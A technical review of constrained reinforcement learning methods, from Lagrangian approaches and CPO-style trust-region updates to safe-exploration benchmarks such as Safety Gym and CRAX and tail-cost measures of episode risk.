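Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a single critic on the result. RCPO still updates the multiplier λ using the original constraint, measured on sampled episodes, so the designer can limit quantities such as average motor torque. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, assuming that gradient descent on the cost never converges to an infeasible one.

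The RCPO experiments used six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 held torque to 13.6% on one walking robot but left it at 28.5% on a humanoid. With RCPO, torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7% on all six robots, slightly over the limit on three. The method remains in use. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) recommends it for limiting long-term climate violations in greenhouses.

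PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It has separate critics for reward and cost, so neither has to relearn its estimates when λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian favours actions with a high A − λA_C, where A and A_C are the advantages computed from reward and cost, as described in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024). An action that adds 0.5 to the return and 0.1 to the cost becomes more likely if λ is below 5 and less likely if λ is above 5.

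SAC-Lagrangian builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. It chooses actions with a high Q − λQ_C, where the cost critic Q_C predicts future cost. Learning off-policy greatly reduces the amount of new experience it needs, but it adjusts the multiplier λ using the critic's predictions rather than the cost of fresh episodes.

### Two policies with the same average

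Under a budget of five hazard steps per episode, one policy might spend five steps in hazards every episode, while another spends none in 49 episodes out of 50 and 250 in the fiftieth. Both average five, so λ stays the same under either. Their Lagrangians differ only in return, so if the second policy earns slightly more, the algorithm ranks it higher for every value of λ.

A multiplier that varies with the state, λ(s), partly answers this objection by weighting cost more heavily in dangerous states. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for motion planning in driving, λ(s) is zero in safe states and grows without limit where no action can satisfy the constraint. Learning λ(s) is harder than learning a single number, and *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier worked well enough in practice, although the theory requires one for each state and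 action.

### A zero budget

When any harm is unacceptable, the natural budget d is zero. Cost is never negative, so J_C − d can't be negative, and the ordinary update can raise λ but not lower it. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that the result is therefore very sensitive to λ's starting value. The agent may stay unsafe for a long time if λ starts too low, or remain too cautious permanently if it starts too high. PID control only partly helps, because its running total can't fall either. Slater's condition also fails, since no policy can have a cost below zero.

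A zero budget works well for the two-road robot, because braking is the best policy at every λ above 10. But if an agent cannot eliminate all of the cost, or has not yet learned how, λ keeps growing and reward counts for less and less.

Wagner and colleagues trained several Lagrangian methods with a zero budget on harder versions of the Safety Gym tasks. In one task, a simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards. PPO-Lagrangian earned an average reward of 2.8 but completed only 47% of episodes without a violation. RCPO completed 85% safely but earned almost no reward. The PID version completed 81% safely, with a reward of −2.3.

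### When the cost estimate is too low

Off-policy versions also tend to underestimate cost. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic then uses its predictions for these actions as training targets, which spreads the error. Suppose the budget is 10, the true cost is 14 and the critic predicts 8. The multiplier should rise by 4η, but it falls by 2η, which reduces the penalty for harm even though the agent is already over budget.

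*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called COX-Q. Several critics each predict a distribution of future costs, and COX-Q pools the predictions and discards the lowest to counter the underestimation. When the predicted cost is already over the limit, the agent explores only in directions that should neither raise cost nor lower reward. Otherwise, it shortens any exploratory step that would take the predicted cost over the limit.

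On four simulated walking robots with a speed limit, COX-Q reached nearly zero cost in tests and kept the cost of collecting data within budget. On five navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding the lowest predictions could slow learning, so Li and colleagues instead used a pessimistic estimate based on the worst predicted outcomes. The final costs met the limit, but early in training the critics still underestimated cost and the agent exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues concluded that in such tasks this underestimation matters more than how the agent explores.

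Li and colleagues also compared the methods in simulated traffic, with 2,000 test drives per scenario. At an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 12 collisions, SAC-Lagrangian 33 and a PID version of PPO 183. Each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 10, and COX-Q had 14 of these events, so its average cost was 0.07 per drive before discounting, seven times the budget of 0.01. During training, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events, fewer than SAC-Lagrangian's 1,755 but more than the 739 of CAL, another off-policy method with a cautious cost estimate. They trained each driving policy only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

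## Trust-region methods: limiting each policy update

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after it measures a cost above budget, so many policies in a training run may break the constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Its algorithm, CPO, predicts how a change to the policy would affect its cost before making the change. These predictions are only reliable for small changes, so CPO also keeps each update within a *trust region*, which limits how far the policy may move.

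### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

CPO measures change by the *KL divergence*. In a state s, a new policy π′ differs from the current policy π by

D_KL(s) = Σₐ π′(a | s) · log[π′(a | s) / π(a | s)]

which is zero if the two choose actions with the same probabilities. CPO requires the average of D_KL over the states that π visits to be at most δ. If a robot chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, δ = 0.01 lets one update change the odds to about 57:43 in every state.

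The difficulty is to find the expected cost of a policy that nobody has run. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity, which they credit to Kakade and Langford:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with states and actions from π′

Here A_C(s, a) is the cost that action a adds compared with π's usual behaviour in s. The identity adds up these differences along the path of the new policy. CPO has no data on that path, so it takes the states from π and only the actions from π′. This gives the *surrogate cost*:

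Ĵ_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with states from π and actions from π′

The surrogate is wrong only to the extent that the two policies visit different states. Achiam and colleagues bound the error in three steps.

1. Let x_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in state s, and let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average A_C under π′. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times Σₛ |x_π′(s) − x_π(s)|.
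2. That sum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average *total variation* between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can redirect the rest of the episode.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation in a state to √(D_KL/2), so its average is at most √(δ/2).

Multiplying the three factors gives a maximum error of √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

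### How CPO makes an update

Each update looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence is at most δ. For a neural network with thousands of weights, this is still too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it. Let v be the change in the weights, let g and b be the slopes of the surrogate return and cost, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The problem becomes

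maximise gᵀv subject to J_C(π) + bᵀv ≤ d and ½vᵀHv ≤ δ

The KL divergence has no linear term because it is zero, and at its minimum, when v = 0. The solution is

v = H⁻¹(g − λb) / μ

where λ is the multiplier on cost and μ is a second multiplier for the trust region. CPO therefore still puts a price on cost, but it calculates the price afresh at every update instead of adjusting the previous one. With a single constraint, a formula gives both multipliers. Inverting H directly would take too long, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative procedure, the conjugate gradient method.

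A policy with two weights illustrates the update. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so that a step can be at most 0.1 long. Each unit increase in the first weight adds 3 to the return, and each unit increase in the second adds 4 to the return and 10 to the cost. The current cost is 9.5 and the budget is 10. Without the cost constraint, the best step is (0.06, 0.08), which adds 0.5 to the return but raises the cost to 10.3. CPO instead takes the step (0.087, 0.05), which adds 0.46 to the return and raises the cost to exactly 10.

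Because the straight-line and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate, CPO then performs a *line search*. It checks the proposed policy against the surrogate cost and the KL limit, both estimated from the episodes already collected, and shortens the step until the policy passes. The line search never runs the new policy, so it can catch errors in the approximations but not errors caused by the new policy visiting different states.

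Sometimes no step within the trust region meets the budget. In the example, a cost of 11.5 would require lowering the second weight by 0.15, and the longest permitted step is 0.1. CPO then makes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

v = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

Here the step is (0, −0.1). It lowers the cost to 10.5 and reduces the return by 0.4. An ordinary update can then bring the cost down to the budget.

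Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin in most of their experiments. A second network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and CPO added this probability to the cost. The agent then incurred some cost for getting close to unsafe states, which also made up for the rarity of violations in the data.

### What the worst-case bound is worth

Since CPO keeps the surrogate cost within d, the true cost of the next policy is at most d plus the error calculated above:

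J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

CPO bounds the worst-case constraint violation at each update, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but the bound is very large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost of each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues' CPO experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which permit an excess of about 5,600 times ε, with budgets between 0.1 and 10.

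Much of the bound's looseness comes from the second and third steps of the derivation. For γ = 0.99, these steps allow the fractions of time spent in each state to change by a total of 14, although the total change can be at most 2 because the fractions always sum to 1.

A smaller δ or ε would tighten the guarantee. With ε = 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than 0.01, to bring the excess below 1. With δ = 0.01, the excess drops below 100 once ε is less than about 0.07. But ε is a maximum over all states, so a single state in which the new policy behaves much worse is enough to push ε above 0.07. Data from the visited states cannot establish that no such state exists.

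Achiam and colleagues derived an update that includes the error term in the constraint. It guarantees that a policy within budget stays within it and that its return never falls. They didn't use this update in practice because its steps would be too small. CPO leaves the error term out, which allows larger steps but without this guarantee.

The bound on the error is proportional to the square root of δ, so it shrinks to zero as δ does. The error does not accumulate across updates, because each update starts from a fresh measurement of J_C(π). However, the bound assumes exact expectations and an exact solution, while CPO uses samples and approximations, so the practical case for CPO rests on experiments. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to run in a circle within a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the measured cost close to the limit through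 most of training, whereas a Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one run of the Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot stayed within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier did.

### Large changes in rare and unvisited states

A limit on the average policy change permits large changes in states that the policy seldom visits. Suppose the delivery robot spends 1% of its discounted time on ice, where it decides by a coin toss whether to push on. Switching to always pushing on has a KL divergence of 0.69 in those states but adds only 0.007 to the average, so a trust region with δ = 0.01 allows the whole change in one update. The cost constraint may still prevent the change, but that constraint also weights icy states by how often the robot visits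 them.

The trust region limits the policy's average change over the states it visits, so it does not limit change in states the policy never visits. An update can change behaviour in those states unintentionally, because the same network weights determine behaviour in every state. The bound on expected cost still holds, since the agent has to behave differently in familiar states before it can reach unfamiliar ones. But by the time it reaches them, many updates may have changed what it does there.

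*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO builds. The paper derived a limit on the KL divergence in every state, but enforcing it would have required far too many constraints. It therefore limited the average KL divergence instead, as a "heuristic approximation", and reported similar performance. Achiam and colleagues later proved a theorem that justifies using the average for expected return and expected cost, but the theorem does not limit how much the policy changes in any one state.

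A policy can change much more in some states than it does on average. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) compared old and new policies on 2,048 held-out transitions in each training round. Under TRPO, the largest KL divergence was sometimes a hundred times the set limit, even among states drawn from the agent's own experience. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy constraints in individual states with high probability, but in practice it also limits only the average KL divergence. This limit replaces the KL terms in the underlying theory, which often lead to very small steps.

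### PCPO, FOCOPS and C-TRPO

Several later algorithms keep CPO's basic problem but solve it differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which first takes the best step for reward within the trust region and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised cost constraint. In the two-weight example with a cost of 9.5, PCPO goes to (0.06, 0.08) and then back to (0.06, 0.05). The return rises by 0.38, less than CPO's 0.46, because PCPO does not use the room left in the trust region after the projection.

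PCPO needs no separate recovery step. From a cost of 11.5, it would move to (0.06, −0.15), which meets the budget in one step if the linear approximation holds. That step is 0.16 long, so it leaves the trust region. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's when the current policy is within budget, but it grows when the policy is over budget, because Yang and colleagues replace δ with δ + (J_C(π) − d)² / (2bᵀH⁻¹b). On four control tasks, they reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than existing methods and about 15% more reward.

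Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, disputed that PCPO consistently outperforms CPO. Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, starts by ignoring the neural network and asking which policy would be best if the probabilities in each state could take any values. The answer has a simple form:

π*(a | s) is proportional to π(a | s) · exp[(A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ]

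The exponential raises the probability of actions that add more reward than weighted cost, and a smaller τ makes the change larger. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* on the sampled states. This avoids CPO's quadratic approximation and the matrix H, but limited samples still cause errors. The ideal policy π* satisfies CPO's worst-case bound, but the network only approximates π*.

Calculating the best λ and τ at every update would be too slow, so Zhang and colleagues keep τ fixed and adjust λ as a Lagrangian method does. They also check the KL divergence in each sampled state and leave out of the update any state where it exceeds δ. This is stricter than CPO's limit on the average divergence, but it doesn't check states that never appear in the sample.

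C-TRPO builds the budget into the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the budget with large overshoots, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the budget. To the KL divergence they add a barrier term that grows as a policy's cost approaches the budget and is infinite beyond it. In one version the term is −log(1 − u) − u, where u is the fraction of the remaining budget that an update would use up. With a weight of 1 on this term and δ = 0.01, u can be at most about 0.13. If the budget is 10 and the cost is 8, the next update can therefore raise the predicted cost to about 8.3, whereas CPO could raise it to 10.

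If C-TRPO could compute the cost of every candidate policy exactly, no update would exceed the budget. It uses the surrogate instead, so violations still occur, and a recovery step like CPO's then lowers the cost. In Milosevic and colleagues' experiments, recovery continued until the cost fell to 80% of the budget, which kept the policy from immediately exceeding the limit again. On eight simulated tasks, C-TRPO achieved returns close to those of the leading methods, with smaller total violations during training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) approximates the same update with a penalty, in the simpler style of PPO.

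### SB-TRPO: asking for part of the possible cost reduction

With a budget of zero, CPO can stay in recovery throughout training. Any policy that still has some chance of incurring a cost is over budget, so CPO keeps reducing cost and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues built a small deterministic example in which this prevents CPO from ever finding the best safe policy.

An agent starts in state s₀, where action a leads to state s₁. In s₁, action a incurs a cost and action b is safe. The best policy takes a in s₀ and b in s₁, which earns a return of γ at no cost. Let p be the probability that the current policy takes a in s₀, and q the probability that it takes a in s₁. Both start strictly between 0 and 1. The cost is proportional to pq, so the agent can lower it either by taking b more often in s₁ or by reaching s₁ less often.

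A recovery step never raises p. If it did, undoing that part of the change would give a policy with a lower cost and a smaller KL divergence, so the step would not have been the best way to reduce cost. The return therefore never exceeds γ times the initial p. If p starts at 0.1, CPO's return is always at most a tenth of the best zero-cost policy's return.

The example depends on CPO remaining in recovery. Wagner and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old one sometimes took. No update can then bring the cost to exactly zero. Achiam and colleagues measured it in the opposite direction, which permits zero probabilities, so their idealised update could sometimes leave recovery. A network with the usual softmax output never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so it faces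 the same obstacle in either direction.

Wagner and colleagues' alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for only part of the possible cost reduction. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy within the trust region, and let β, the *safety bias*, be a number above 0 and at most 1. The idealised update is

maximise J_R(π′) subject to J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) − β · (J_C(π) − c*) and average KL divergence ≤ δ

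Setting β = 1 requires the largest possible reduction and reproduces CPO with a zero budget. With a smaller β, the agent can use some of the permitted change to earn reward. In the example, it can become safer in s₁ without also avoiding it, and then go there more often as the risk falls.

For the two-weight policy with a cost of 11.5, the largest possible reduction is 1. With β = 0.75, the value Wagner and colleagues used in their main experiments, the cost must fall by at least 0.75. The best step that achieves this is (0.066, −0.075), which lowers the return by 0.10, compared with 0.40 for CPO's recovery step. The practical algorithm instead mixes the best step for reward with the best step for reducing cost, giving the second just enough weight to reach the required reduction. Here the mixture is (0.008, −0.075), which lowers the return by 0.275. The cost-reducing step conflicts with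 reward in this example; when it does not, a sufficiently small mixed step is guaranteed not to lower the return.

Wagner and colleagues prove that in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the cost under the idealised update converges to the lowest level that any policy can achieve. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best return among the policies with that lowest cost. When a zero-cost policy exists, the cost therefore converges to zero and, for β below 1, the return converges to the best available at zero cost. They prove the cost result by contradiction. Cost never rises from one update to the next, so it must converge. If its limit were above the minimum, shifting the occupancy measure slightly towards that of a lower-cost policy would reduce the cost while staying inside the trust region. The update would have to achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction, which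 would eventually take the cost below its supposed limit.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, and that the algorithm knows the true return and cost of every policy in the trust region and solves each update exactly. In practice, SB-TRPO estimates slopes from samples and trains a neural network on continuous states. It did well in Wagner and colleagues' experiments but still incurred costs on the harder tasks. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it sets no limit on the harm done during training. Wagner and colleagues leave that problem aside and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage.

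## Benchmarks for safe exploration and what their scores measure

Evidence that constrained methods work comes mainly from experiments, because the practical algorithms only approximate the updates that their theorems cover. Many of these experiments use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on what the two benchmarks count as harm and how they add it up.

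### Safety Gym

The floor with a goal and hazards is one of 18 constrained environments in Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues provide three robots. Point turns and drives, Car has to coordinate two wheels, and Doggo must learn to walk on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reach a series of goals, press whichever button is highlighted, and push a box to a series of goals. Level 1 environments contain some dangerous objects, and level 2 contains many more. Another nine environments have no dangers, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task.

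Besides hazards, the dangers include fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Ray and colleagues combine these into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step, so the total measures how long unsafe contact lasts, but not how severe it is. A robot that hits a pillar hard and bounces off after one step has a total cost of 1, while one that leans gently against it for 25 steps has a total cost of 25.

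Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limit the average cost per episode to 25 in their experiments. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still meet the constraint. They recommend three measures: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training, which they call the *cost rate*. They rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward.

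A training run that averages a cost of exactly 25 per episode has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues prefer this measure to counting only costs above the budget, because costs within the budget also represent things that went wrong. They acknowledge some weaknesses. A run that alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, and high costs at the start of a long run can have little effect on its cost rate.

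Even a low cost rate can mean a lot of harm over a long training run. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 means 250,000 unsafe steps. They trained Doggo for 100 million steps, so the same rate means 2.5 million. They point out that an algorithm that neither stores old experience nor learns a model of its environment has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

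### CPO against Lagrangian methods in 2019

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO in all 18 environments, training each algorithm three times per environment. The table gives their averages, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure. Excess cost is the amount by which the average episode cost exceeds 25, or zero if it does not.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
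|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO removed about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98%. This contradicted earlier experiments by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO kept closer to its limit, and OpenAI described the result as surprising. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than those in the earlier tests. They had also left out the second network that Achiam and colleagues used to predict failures.

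CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but it ranks below them when compliance comes first. In some environments, the Lagrangian methods gave up much of their return to comply. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero, so its low cost there is not much of an achievement. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warned that the settings might not show any of them at its best.

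### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on a software library that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and added more robots and tasks, camera input, and a library of 16 algorithms. One added navigation task rewards a robot for driving around a circle that extends beyond the permitted area, so the best safe route cuts off part of the circle.

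In the velocity tasks, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. Every constrained algorithm's average cost across six of these tasks was within the cost limit of 25, although TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 60 on the humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than unconstrained PPO. Results varied much more on the navigation tasks, which Ji and colleagues link to their greater randomness.

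Ji and colleagues also compared their code with OpenAI's. On four navigation tasks, CPO's average cost was about 70 with OpenAI's code and 38 with Ji's, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 23 and 27. CPO still had the higher cost, but much of its disadvantage in the 2019 result came from the implementation. During training, CPO also stayed closer to the budget than PPO-Lagrangian, which spent more time far above and far below it.

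Small changes to the environment can also make scores incomparable. Li and colleagues followed two earlier papers in making the simulation time step of their navigation tasks 2.5 times as long as the original, to speed up learning. A robot that crosses a hazard at a given speed then spends about 60% fewer steps inside it, so the same path has a lower cost.

### CRAX: more runs and more kinds of task

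Training one algorithm on one task takes many millions of steps, which limits how often researchers can repeat a run. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. On three tasks shared with Safety-Gymnasium, it reached between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak speed. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

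CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Some are new, such as walking under a low ceiling, crossing a path without stepping on hazards, and walking with certain legs off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO on all 24 combinations of task and level, and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below the budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 combinations but had the highest return of any safe policy in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty while the constraint is broken, was safe in 17 and had the highest return in eight. Unconstrained PPO was safe in three, so meeting the budget in those cases did not require a safe method.

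The extra speed also let Tomilin and colleagues measure how much results depend on chance. They trained every method 20 times on the easiest version of each task, then calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average with three runs and about ±22% with five. The 2019 comparison used three runs per environment, so its rankings on any single task are doubtful, although averaging over its 18 environments reduces the noise.

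Settings unrelated to safety can also change a ranking. On the box-pushing task, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 when the limit on PPO's policy updates was 0.3. Reducing the limit to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The tasks were harder with camera images as input. No method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the constrained methods lost reward without reliably staying within budget.

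Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as an expected cost of at most d from *every* starting state. Their test is weaker because it averages over 128 episodes, so a few bad starting layouts may hardly affect the result.

### One line of a results table

Ji and colleagues report that on the level 1 goal task with the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 26.32 and a cost of 48.20. The constrained policy achieved 72% of PPO's return with 47% of its cost, and its average cost was within the budget. Because every episode has a new layout, the robot cannot have done this by memorising a route.

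How confident we can be that the true average is below 25 depends on how much cost varies between episodes. Ji and colleagues used ten evaluation rounds over several training runs. If that amounted to 30 episodes, and their costs had a standard deviation of 40, the standard error would be 40/√30, or about 7. The true average could then easily be 15 or 35.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) obtained a very different average on this task. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, they tested three TRPO-Lagrangian policies on 100 new layouts each, with the same budget, and found an average return of 25.7 and an average cost of 47, which is almost what Ji and colleagues report for PPO with no constraint. The figure of 22.87 therefore describes particular training runs and settings, and another team's TRPO-Lagrangian may behave quite differently.

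Even an exact average does not show how cost is spread across episodes. The share of episodes without any violation could be as low as zero, or as high as 97.7% if all the cost came from a few episodes that the robot spent entirely inside hazards. Neither extreme is likely, but the average cannot rule them out. Tetteh and Fleming found that CPO averaged a cost of 19 on this task but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

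The entry also covers only the finished policy and leaves out the cost rate, so it does not show how often the robot entered hazards while learning. The test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, so the entry cannot show whether the robot copes with larger hazards, a slippery floor or a faulty sensor. Ray and colleagues did not set aside layouts for testing, though their software allows it. They proposed one transfer experiment that changes the safety requirements but keeps the task, and another that changes the task but keeps the safety requirements. In the second, an agent might forget its safe habits as it learns the new task. The standard score includes neither experiment. Kwon and colleagues measured losses on new patients in a diabetes simulator, which suggests that this omission matters.

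### Is 25 an acceptable number?

Ray and colleagues begin their paper with the example of robots that work with people and should never injure them while exploring. Their experiments, however, allow 25 unsafe steps per episode, so if the pillars in their environments stood for people, a robot could hit someone in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

In Safety Gym, a cost budget of 25 tests whether an algorithm can meet a limit that someone else has chosen. Almost any limit would serve this purpose, provided the agent has to give up some reward to meet it. The budget was not meant as a safety standard. Safety Gym supplies the costs and leaves the budget to the designer of the system, and its environments are only loosely based on real robotics problems.

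But the cost limit of 25 has since become a convention. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used it for navigation tasks, speed-limit tasks and a third set of tasks in a different simulator. In CRAX, some costs grow with the depth of the robot's foot inside a hazard or its height above a limit, so 25 no longer corresponds to a fixed number of unsafe steps. A policy that counts as safe on two tasks may slightly exceed a speed limit on one and walk through hazards on the other.

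A budget is the right constraint for some costs, such as tyre wear on the delivery robots. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives fuel and total exposure as examples and contrasts them with limits on joint torque or ground force, which apply at every step. Injuries are a third case, because safe trips elsewhere do not make up for them.

Collisions between vehicles are a harder case. OpenAI described a self-driving car whose designer chooses an acceptable collision rate at the start of training. Accepting some risk is reasonable for minor bumps and hard to avoid even for serious crashes, since no car can drive in traffic with zero risk of collision. The objection to a limit of 25 is therefore that it is far too high, and that good results at 25 may not carry over to much lower limits. Hazra and colleagues varied the limit on two navigation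 tasks and found that their method could meet a range of values. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and reported the share of episodes without any violation.

Very low limits also require far more testing. If a policy completes 128 independent test episodes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 2.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 episodes without a collision. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 30 million steps, which CRAX could run in about half a minute at its top speed. The result would hold only for the conditions in the simulator.

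## Rare states: how an acceptable average hides the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming give a simple example of an average that hides bad episodes. Of 100 episodes, 90 have zero cost and ten have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A designer who cares about those ten episodes can limit how often the cost exceeds the budget, or limit the average over only the worst episodes.

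### Chance constraints and tail cost

A *chance constraint* sets a minimum probability μ that an episode stays within budget:

P(C ≤ d) ≥ μ

where C is the total cost of the episode. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the same requirement as a limit on a quantile: the smallest value that C stays at or below with probability μ must be no more than d. In the example, 90% of episodes are within budget, so the policy satisfies the constraint for μ = 0.9 but not for μ = 0.95. It would still satisfy it for μ = 0.9 if the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each, because a chance constraint counts violations and ignores their size.

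*Tail cost*, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), does depend on their size. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of C. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, it is the average of the ten most costly episodes. Here that is 100, and it would rise to 1,000 if those episodes cost 1,000 each.

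If the tail cost for α = 0.1 is within budget, then at least 90% of episodes are too, since the average of the worst tenth cannot be lower than the mildest episode in it. But the tail cost and the share of episodes over budget can give very different impressions of a policy. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent has two chances to move, each move adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, and the budget is 1.95. A policy that takes each chance 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, but it moves twice, and so exceeds the budget, in 81% of episodes. Its tail cost is 2, only 0.05 over the budget.

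Because cost is never negative, the tail cost can be at most 1/α times the mean, so with a mean of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average up to 250. The delivery robot, which pushes on in half of its encounters with ice, incurs a cost of 1 on 1% of trips. Its tail cost for α = 0.1 is 0.1, ten times its budget of 0.01. To meet the budget, it would have to push on in only 5% of encounters. But tail cost is still an average, so it depends on how common ice is. If ice appeared on one trip in 1,000, the robot could push on every time and have a tail cost of exactly 0.01. A constraint that had to hold with probability one would not allow this.

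### The tail costs of trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail costs of five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25. Each final policy ran for 100 episodes in new layouts, taking its average action instead of a random one. In the table, tail cost covers the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
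|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
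| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

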